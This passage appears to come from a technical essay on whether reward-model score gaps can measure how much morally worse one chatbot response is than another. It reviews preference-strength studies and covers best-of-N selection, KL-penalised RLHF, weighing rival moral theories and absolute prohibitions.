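Whitfill and Slocum asked people how strongly they preferred one response to another. They hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, who judged over 25,000 pairs from Bai and colleagues' data and Chatbot Arena. For each pair, a labeller ranked the responses and entered the most they would be happy to spend to get the better one, though they didn't actually pay. Stating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response. Labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time on a small separate set of pairs.

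They then trained one version of a chatbot on the choices, using direct preference optimization, and another on the amounts, using the squared difference between the score gap and the stated amount as the loss. On held-out pairs, the average squared error between gaps and amounts was 56% smaller for the version trained on amounts.

The 56% figure is weaker evidence against Bradley–Terry gaps than it looks, because squared error depends on the scale of the gaps. If people would pay $1, $2 and $3 for three improvements and the gaps are 3, 6 and 9, the gaps are exactly proportional to the amounts, but the average squared error is 18.7. Dividing the gaps by 3 would reduce the error to zero.

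The researchers partly dealt with this by rescaling the amounts before training, so that their standard deviation matched that of gaps from Bradley–Terry models. But matching the spread doesn't give the best fit when two sets of numbers are only loosely related. Suppose both have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.3. The mean squared error is then 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4. Predicting a gap of zero for every pair would lower the error to 1, and multiplying the choice-trained gaps by 0.3 would lower it to 0.91. A model with an error 56% below 1.4 would be at 0.62, which is only 32% below 0.91. The paper doesn't report the error after refitting the multiplier, so some of the improvement could come from scale alone.

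The version trained on amounts also had the advantage of learning from the same five people whose answers it had to predict, and its training minimised the squared error that the test measured. It could therefore have learned their habits with numbers, such as a typical amount, as well as their sense of what matters. A fairer test would include a control version trained on the same amounts shuffled among the pairs, with the preferred response in each pair left unchanged. The original version would have to predict better than this control to show that it had learned which improvements were worth more.

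Whitfill and Slocum also point out that the amounts are more tightly clustered than a logistic distribution, which they consider evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. But the model assumes only that the noise in judgements of a single pair is logistic, not that the true differences follow any particular distribution across pairs, so the shape of the distribution can't refute it.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the amounts measure something real. Labellers compared two chatbots that differed on only three prompts. They chose the better response to each prompt, said how much the improvement was worth, and then said which chatbot they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured a chatbot the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92%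 and 33%. The stated amounts evidently helped predict how people trade improvements against each other. However, the choice-based method had only one choice per prompt, so this doesn't show how well gaps based on many repeated choices would have done.

### Whether money can express moral difference

The method assumes that each additional dollar matters equally to a labeller, so that an improvement worth $5 is five times as valuable as one worth $1. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which corrects for someone who gives amounts twice as large as everyone else's, but not for someone whose amounts level off. If a labeller would pay $5 to replace the white lie, but stops at $50 to replace the adult dose because they can't spare more, the ratio of ten partly reflects how much money they have.

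How much a labeller would pay also depends on whose interests they have in mind. Someone who imagines being the user might pay nothing to avoid a response that advises spreading a rumour about a friend, because the friend bears the harm. Others may consider it wrong to put a price on a child's safety. That labellers don't actually pay is a smaller worry, since Whitfill and Slocum cite economics research that found no major difference between real and hypothetical payments. But that research concerned ordinary willingness to pay and may not carry over to moral harm.

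For some labels, they avoided money by giving a reference improvement a value of 1 and asking for all other values relative to it. Researchers use similar magnitude estimates to measure the seriousness of crimes. A developer testing moral scores should probably prefer this method to money, with an explicit instruction to judge moral harm to everyone affected.

### Inferring strength from speed and agreement

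Kaufmann and colleagues tried to learn how strong people's preferences are without asking them to rate that strength. They assume that people usually choose faster when their preference is stronger. Because some people read faster than others, their method, ResponseRank, compares response times only within groups, such as pairs judged by the same person, and uses only the order of those times.

Suppose a rater takes three seconds to choose the sound paracetamol advice and nine seconds to choose the tactful note. ResponseRank ranks the medicine pair first, the white-lie pair second and an imaginary pair with a gap of zero last. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the gaps for the medicine and white-lie pairs, the model gives this ranking a probability of

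$$\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2}+1}$$

With a gap of 4 for the medicine pair and 2 for the white-lie pair, the probability is 76%. Swapping the gaps would lower it to 12%, so training favours a larger gap for the faster choice. A Bradley–Terry loss would be the same either way. When a group contains only one pair, ResponseRank reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

The method also works with other signals of strength, including agreement among annotators. But annotators will both choose quickly and agree when one response has an obvious spelling mistake.

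### Correlating differences

To check whether a model has learned strength, Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation. If $u$ is the true value of an item and $\hat u$ is the model's score, it is the ordinary correlation, across pairs of items, between the sizes of the true and predicted differences:

$$\text{Corr}\big(|u(X)-u(X')|,\;|\hat u(X)-\hat u(X')|\big)$$

The four replies to the user who found a wallet are to return it untouched (A), take the cash and return the rest (B), keep everything (C), and keep everything and deny finding it (D). Suppose a judge values them at 10, 4, 1 and 0. Model 1 scores them 5, 2, 0.5 and 0, while Model 2 spaces them evenly at 3, 2, 1 and 0.

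| Pair | Judge's difference | Model 1's gap | Model 2's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| A and C | 9 | 4.5 | 2 |
| A and D | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| B and C | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B and D | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Correlation with the judge's differences | | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Model 1 gets a perfect score of 1 because its gaps are exactly half the judge's differences. The measure ignores direction, so a model that reversed all of Model 1's preferences would also get 1. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore intend it to be used alongside accuracy.

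They also describe zero as the baseline correlation for a model that has learned nothing about distances, however accurate its ordering. But Model 2's scores contain only the order of the replies and still give a correlation of 0.77. Replies at opposite ends of a ranking tend to be further apart than neighbours, so a correct order usually produces a positive correlation by itself. They checked their baseline by shuffling the sizes of the differences among pairs. Scores couldn't normally produce the shuffled differences, because the gap between the first and third replies has to equal the gap between the first and second plus the gap between the second and third. A better baseline would replace a model's scores with their ranks and recalculate the correlation.

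In simulations with known values, ResponseRank beat the Bradley–Terry model on this measure. Each run trained a small network on 50 comparisons with simulated response times, and the results are averages over 100 runs:

| How the simulated choices arose | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better item always won | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Choices followed a Bradley–Terry model | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
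| Evidence built up over time until it triggered a choice | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

The drop after shuffling shows that the response times carried useful information. The Bradley–Terry model reached a correlation of 0.53 when the better item always won. Those choices contained no noise, so the model couldn't have learned from choice frequencies which differences were larger. Its correlation must have come from the order of the items and from how the network generalised between similar ones.

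Response times did worse on real data. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref with different signals of preference strength and scored them on RewardBench 2. The Bradley–Terry model scored 52.6, while ResponseRank scored 55.6 with annotator agreement but only 47.2 with response times. Using annotators' statements of "slight" or "clear" preference gave 53.2, and the difference from Bradley–Terry could easily be chance. The response times mostly tracked text length, and they included time that annotators spent on other questions and on writing justifications.

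RewardBench 2 scores don't measure strength. The researchers don't report a distance correlation for the language models because nobody knows the true values. They suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on a whole dataset and using its scores in place of the true values when evaluating models trained on less data. This could show how quickly a method learns Bradley–Terry gaps, but it couldn't test whether those gaps measure moral strength, because it would assume that they do.

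### The case that ordinary training learns some strength

Kaufmann and colleagues nevertheless argue that ordinary Bradley–Terry training captures some information about preference strength, because its loss rewards accurate predictions of how reliable choices are and the network generalises between similar responses. They add that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably work badly if the gaps were arbitrary.

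The argument makes it plausible that gaps contain some information about strength, though its proponents concede that this information can be weak and noisy. It supports a moral reading of the gaps only if moral differences are what make choices more reliable. A chatbot can improve considerably from rewards that put responses in roughly the right order, so its success doesn't show that a gap of 4 represents a difference twice as large as a gap of 2 does.

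### A test for moral scores

To test whether score gaps measure how much worse one response is morally, a developer could take a few hundred held-out pairs with small and large gaps in several types of harm, such as dishonesty, dangerous advice and cruelty. Judges who didn't supply the training data would rate how much morally worse one response in each pair is than the other. Half the judges could use the white-lie pair as a benchmark worth 10, and the other half could use a more serious pair with a larger number.

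Judges should see both responses, with no hint of which one scores higher or which one anyone chose before. Wu asked 50 people to choose between chatbot responses and then justify their choices. On some trials the page presented the response they had rejected as their choice, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. People asked to explain how much better their choice was might therefore defend whichever response they were told they had chosen.

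An answer should count as negative when a judge thinks the higher-scored response is worse. If the developer recorded only the size of each difference, random disagreement about two equally good responses would average to a positive number instead of zero.

The developer can then check whether the judged difference rises with the gap. If it doesn't, even "a larger gap means a larger moral difference" fails. If it does, the relation could still have several shapes:

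| Relation | Judged difference at gaps of 1, 2 and 4 | Correlation with the gap | Difference at 4 relative to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through zero | 10, 20, 40 | 1.00 | 2.0 times |
| Straight line starting at 10 | 20, 30, 50 | 1.00 | 1.7 times |
| Exponential curve | 10, 30, 150 | 0.98 | 5.0 times |

A gap twice as large means a response is judged twice as much worse only if the relation between gaps and judged differences is a straight line through zero. A high correlation isn't enough to show this, so the developer should plot the average judgement at each size of gap and check for curvature and an offset at zero. If the relation is a smooth curve, the developer can still use it to convert gaps into judged differences.

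Judgements of strength are noisy, which limits how well any score could predict them. If averages from a new set of judges would correlate at 0.81 with the original averages, even a perfect measure of strength would correlate with the original averages at only 0.9. The gaps also contain errors, which flatten the line that predicts judged strength from the gaps. Averaging the gaps from several training runs would reduce the errors that come from chance in training.

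The slope also has to be the same for every type of harm. Suppose each point of score gap corresponds to 5 units of judged difference for dishonesty and 20 for dangerous advice. A 4-point gap in dishonesty would then represent 20 units, and a 2-point gap in dangerous advice would represent 40. The larger score gap would correspond to the smaller judged difference, even though the relation is linear within each type.

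Detecting this takes a fair number of pairs. With 100 pairs per type, gaps with a standard deviation of 2, and judgements that typically fall 20 units from the line, each slope would have a standard error of about 1. It would then be easy to tell a slope of 10 from a slope of 20, but borderline whether we could tell it from a slope of 13.

Some groups of judges may give larger numbers than others, so the developer should first allow each group's slopes to be scaled by a single multiplier. If one group's slopes are 5 for dishonesty and 10 for dangerous advice, and another's are 10 and 20, the groups agree about proportions. If the second group's slopes are instead 20 and 10, no multiplier can reconcile them, and the developer would have to say whose moral judgements the gaps represent.

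Finally, the test should include obvious but trivial flaws and grave harms that are easy to miss. A spelling mistake might produce a gap of 4 and a judged moral difference of zero. The paracetamol answer that repeats the right dose too often might produce a gap near zero, though judges who know about the danger call it far worse than the sound advice. A good fit on ordinary pairs could hide both kinds of error. The test should also check for effects of length, since the correlation between score and length in Wu's small reward model rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped.

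### Existing evidence on harm

A brief search found no study that had run any part of this test on moral or harm data. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Probing Preference Representations*, which used Ji and colleagues' severity labels to examine reward models' internal representations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes before reducing them to a score. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether a response was harmless, slightly harmful or more seriously harmful. The best result was 87%, but one 13-billion-parameter reward model's representations yielded only 48%, compared with 73% for an ordinary chatbot of the same size.

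Some reward models therefore contain much information about severity, but the score may not reflect it. The classifier can combine the model's internal numbers in whatever way best predicts harm, while the score uses a combination fixed during the reward model's training. Huo and colleagues also merged moderate and severe harm into a single class, so their test couldn't show whether a model distinguishes the two.

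Outside ethics, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared reward-model scores with rankings from a website where people vote on which of any two things they rank higher. Agreement was modest, with an average rank correlation of 0.29, meaning that about 65% of pairs were in the same order. It was weaker among the 100 lowest-rated items (0.08) than among the 100 highest-rated (0.19). If moral scores follow this pattern, they will be least reliable among the worst responses, so a developer should include many pairs in which both responses are harmful.

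## Deciding what the scores may be used for

Some uses of the scores require more information from the gaps than others. Picking the best of several responses requires only that the scores put them in the right order. Reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the gaps. Accepting a worse response to one prompt in exchange for a better response to another requires gaps that are comparable across prompts. Weighing rival moral theories requires a unit that the theories share.

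### Picking the best response

In best-of-N selection, a chatbot writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that the expected quality of the kept response depends only on how the scores rank the responses.

The order does have to be right among the top-scoring responses. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top-scoring 1% of the chatbot's possible responses almost half the time, so a few badly overrated responses can make the results much worse. In one experiment by Gui and colleagues, a reward model scored answers to maths problems without seeing the questions. It did best when choosing among 4 answers, and its share of correct picks was 6 percentage points lower with 256. In simulations where scoring errors were largest for the worst responses, choosing from a large pool could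 be worse than choosing at random.

Such declines were rare in public data from several fields and occurred only in code generation. But moral scores may be vulnerable to them, because raters miss subtle harms. A larger pool of responses is more likely to include one that gives the right dose of paracetamol but says to take it too often, and that response could outscore sound advice.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a softer version of the method that does use the sizes of the gaps. The developer picks randomly among the candidates, with chances proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. If the only two candidates are the sound advice and the adult dose, and the sound advice scores 4 points higher, it is picked 98% of the time when $\lambda$ is 1 and 88% of the time when $\lambda$ is 2.

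### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

RLHF usually penalises a chatbot for moving away from the model it started as. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting model's probability of giving a response and $\pi$ for the trained chatbot's. Training tries to maximise

$$\text{average score}-\beta\times\text{average of }\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}$$

where both averages run over the trained chatbot's own responses. The average logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot has moved. The developer chooses $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the chatbot closer to the starting model.

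To find the best probabilities for one prompt, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from response B to response A. For each unit of probability moved, the average score rises by $r_A-r_B$, and the penalty rises by

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)}-\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right]$$

At the optimum these two amounts are equal, since otherwise moving a little more probability one way or the other would help. Rearranging gives

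$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the equivalent formula for each response's probability and point out that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the optimum unchanged.

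Suppose the starting model gives the two responses in each pair equally often:

| | White-lie pair (gap of 2) | Medicine pair (gap of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of the better response, $\beta=1$ | 7.4 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| Odds of the better response, $\beta=0.5$ | 55 to 1 | 2,981 to 1 |

When $\beta$ is 1, training multiplies the chatbot's odds of choosing one response over another by the raters' odds of preferring it. A chatbot that was equally likely to choose either response before training would then choose the white lie over tactful silence 12% of the time, as the raters do. A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the majority's preference, and Halpern and colleagues warn that even a small gap can then shift a lot of probability. A gap of 0.5 means that only 62% of raters prefer the higher-scoring response, but with $\beta$ at 0.1 it multiplies the chatbot's odds of choosing that response by 148.

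Only the ratio of the gap to $\beta$ matters, so multiplying the scores on all prompts by the same factor makes no difference if $\beta$ is multiplied by it too. For example, if the raters become twice as noisy on every pair, all the gaps halve, and halving $\beta$ restores the original result. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) likewise treats $\beta$ as something that can be absorbed into the reward.

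This doesn't work when the unit varies between prompts. Suppose the true differences in the two pairs are equal, but raters' judgments of the white-lie pair were twice as noisy, so its gap is 2 instead of 4. With $\beta$ at 1, training multiplies the odds by 7.4 for the white lie and 55 for the medicine. Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 would raise the white-lie multiplier to 55, but it would also raise the medicine multiplier to 2,981. The developer would need a separate $\beta$ for each prompt. Setting it would require an estimate of that prompt's noise, which one comparison per prompt can't provide. Without that correction, training changes the chatbot least on the subjects that raters find hardest to judge.

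### Trading one prompt against another

The formula assumes that training can adjust the responses to each prompt separately. A real chatbot uses the same parameters for every prompt, so improving its response to one can worsen its response to another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples while they trained a chatbot with direct preference optimization. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

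They prove that data on which response is better can't always settle such trade-offs. Their theorem says that no training method that sees only the direction of each preference can pick the most preferred chatbot for every possible set of available chatbots and every possible preference among them. The proof needs only two prompts. Suppose a developer can release one of these chatbots:

| | Paracetamol question | Thank-you note |
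|---|---|---|
| Chatbot 1 | Sound advice | White lie |
| Chatbot 2 | Adult dose | Tactful silence |

One developer's users will follow the medical advice directly, so the developer prefers Chatbot 1. Another developer has a pharmacist check every medical answer before the user sees it, so that developer prefers Chatbot 2. Both label the sound advice as better than the adult dose, and silence as better than the lie. Their datasets are identical, so any training method must give them the same chatbot, which will be wrong for one of them.

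The theorem assumes that each pair has a fixed label, however often someone judges it. This excludes the information about strength that Bradley–Terry gaps are supposed to contain. If judgements varied and were equally noisy on both prompts, the first developer's labels would favour the better response more consistently on the paracetamol question than on the thank-you note, and the second developer's might do the reverse. With enough repeated judgements, a training method could distinguish the two developers. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that score gaps are useless for trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum reject them for other reasons, mainly that an obvious flaw can be trivial and that most pairs have only one label.

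If one chatbot gives a better response than another to some prompts and an equally good one to the rest, we can choose it by knowing which responses are better, without knowing by how much. So the theorem does not mean that ordinary training always fails when there are trade-offs.

When a trade-off is unavoidable, the developer needs less than a full scale of badness. Whitfill and Slocum show that if a sum of scores represents someone's preferences among chatbots, we can multiply all the scores by the same positive number and add a different constant for each prompt without changing those preferences. The constants don't matter because every chatbot answers every prompt, so they raise or lower every chatbot's total by the same amount. But multiplying only the paracetamol scores by a quarter would reduce the paracetamol gap from 4 to 1. Chatbot 2 would then beat Chatbot 1, because the white-lie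 gap would still be 2.

A simulation suggests that knowing how much better one response is, and not only which is better, can matter a lot. Whitfill and Slocum treated another reward model's scores as the truth. They trained one chatbot on the differences between responses' scores and another only on which response scored higher. The first chatbot's average true score improved by 50% more, and it was better after 2,000 training steps than the second was after 14,000. Unlike people's judgements of how much better a response is, though, these differences were exact.

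### Weighing moral theories

Some developers may want a chatbot to respect several moral theories because they are unsure which is right. One rule for doing this is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, we multiply its choiceworthiness according to each theory by our credence in that theory (how likely we think it is to be true) and add up the results. We then choose the option with the highest total.

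When the dying woman asks about her grandson, who is in prison, response A gently tells her the truth and response B falsely says he has a job abroad. Suppose we have a credence of 0.6 in a theory centred on honesty, which favours A by 1, and 0.4 in a theory that counts only well-being, which favours B by 2. Weighted by credence, A's advantage is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B's is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the rule selects B.

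MacAskill and colleagues explain that this calculation requires each theory to measure choiceworthiness on an interval scale and all the theories to share a unit. If the well-being theory only ranked the responses, we could replace its 2 with 1 or 100 without misrepresenting it, and the choice between A and B would depend on which number we picked. Without a shared unit, we could halve all of the well-being theory's numbers even if they were on an interval scale, and the calculation would then favor A.

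A theory's judgements about risk can supply an interval scale. Suppose that, under a form of utilitarianism, saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of saving two others. Then the difference in value between saving nobody and saving one person must equal the difference between saving one and saving two. This works for theories whose judgements about gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility.

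A common unit is harder to find, even for similar theories. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. In their example, utilitarians measure a life by its length in years and prioritarians by the square root of that length. Giving nine more years to someone aged 16 is worth 9 on the utilitarian scale and 1 on the prioritarian scale. Treating these as equal would make one prioritarian unit worth 9 utilitarian units, but doing the same for someone aged 64 would make it worth more than 16.

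Reward models don't solve this problem, because their score gaps also depend on how noisy the judges are. A developer could train one model on judges who apply the honesty theory and another on judges who apply the well-being theory, and both would give gaps in log-odds. But if the well-being judges are twice as noisy as the honesty judges, perhaps because it is hard to predict how the woman will feel, the learned gap for well-being is 1 instead of 2. B's advantage then falls to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and A wins with 0.6, even though neither the theories nor our credences have changed. A wins whenever the well-being judges are more than a third noisier than the honesty judges.

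MacAskill and colleagues propose "variance voting" for theories that have interval scales but no common unit. It rescales the theories so that their choiceworthiness has the same variance, which they argue gives each theory equal influence. A developer could adapt the idea by dividing each reward model's gaps by their standard deviation over a shared set of pairs. Suppose this standard deviation is 1 for both models when the judges are equally careful. If the well-being judges become twice as noisy, their model's standard deviation falls to 0.5 and its gap between A and B falls to 1. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation still gives 2, so B wins again.

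The correction works only if a theory's judges are equally noisy on all pairs, or at least their noise changes by the same factor throughout. It also removes any real difference in how much is at stake according to each theory. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend weighting each option's Borda count by credence. With two responses, this means following the theory we find more credible, so A wins.

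### Whether duties have degrees

For theories based on duties, we first have to ask whether wrongness has degrees, which some philosophers deny. Some Stoics held that all moral mistakes are equal. A modern version of the argument is that an act is wrong if it isn't permitted, and an act can't be more or less unpermitted. If that is right, a reward model trained to follow a duty-based theory could separate wrong responses from permissible ones, but the sizes of its score gaps would have no moral meaning.

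In *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, Hurka replies that wrongness can be all-or-nothing while its seriousness varies. Being over six feet tall is also all-or-nothing, yet one person can be much further over six feet than another. Hurka builds on the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, duties that hold unless a stronger duty outweighs them. Hurka thinks we can say that the duty not to murder is more than ten times as strong as the duty to keep a promise.

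There is a good reason to give duties numerical strengths on a theory like Ross's, because we have to add those strengths when several duties count against an act, and multiply a duty's strength by a probability when an act only might break it. Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, also argues that rightness and wrongness vary on a continuous scale, but treats this as a problem for some duty-based theories.

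Even people who agree on the strength of every duty can disagree about how serious a wrong is. Suppose one act breaks a duty of strength 10 while fulfilling one of strength 6, and another breaks a duty of strength 6 while fulfilling one of strength 1. If only the broken duty counts, the first act is the more serious wrong, by 10 to 6. If we subtract the strength of the duty each act fulfils, the second is more serious, by 5 to 4.

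Hurka finds subtraction more plausible for duties to do good than for the duty not to steal. Someone who should have saved ten people from drowning but saved six deserves some credit for the six, whereas stealing money to repay a debt seems hardly less wrong than stealing it for another purpose. A developer who asks judges how much worse one response is should therefore tell them whether the good that response does counts in its favour.

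Other duty-based theories may rank wrongs without giving distances between them. MacAskill and colleagues suggest this reading of Kant, for whom murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. They don't think it makes sense to ask whether the step from lying to murder is larger than the step from failing to help to lying. Hurka's argument doesn't settle whether such a theory has distances, because it relies on weighing duties against each other.

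### Absolute prohibitions

A finite score gap can't represent an absolute prohibition. Suppose a theory forbids lying whatever the consequences but also values each life saved equally. If a lie lowered the score by 1,000 and each life saved raised it by 1, lying to save 1,001 people would be right. The same would happen with any finite penalty, given enough lives.

Treating a forbidden act as infinitely bad creates a different problem for expected choiceworthiness. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten people by telling a lie. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, which strongly favours the lie, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids it. Any positive credence multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity, so under this rule Doug should let ten people die. If he also has a tiny credence in a theory that absolutely forbids letting them die, both options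 have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, and the rule doesn't rank one above the other.

Their main reply is that infinite stakes cause the same trouble when the uncertainty is about facts, such as whether going to church leads to an infinitely good afterlife, so the problem isn't specific to moral uncertainty. They also suggest treating an absolutist theory as only a ranking and using the Borda count, so that a theory with 1% credence has a correspondingly small influence.

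A Bradley–Terry model can't represent an absolute prohibition either. Suppose every rater thinks lying is absolutely forbidden, but one judgement in a hundred favours the lie by mistake. Those mistakes limit the gap between an honest response and a lie to 4.6, so a few small improvements on other prompts could outweigh one additional lie. Within a single prompt, training with $\beta$ at 1 would make the lie 99 times rarer relative to the honest response, but no finite gap can reduce its probability to zero.

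A developer who wants an absolute prohibition should therefore enforce it outside the score, for example by discarding every response that contains a lie before ranking the rest. Software that detects lies will make mistakes, so the developer still has to decide how confident the software must be before it blocks a response. The developer has to weigh missed lies against honest responses blocked by mistake, and the prohibition doesn't determine how.
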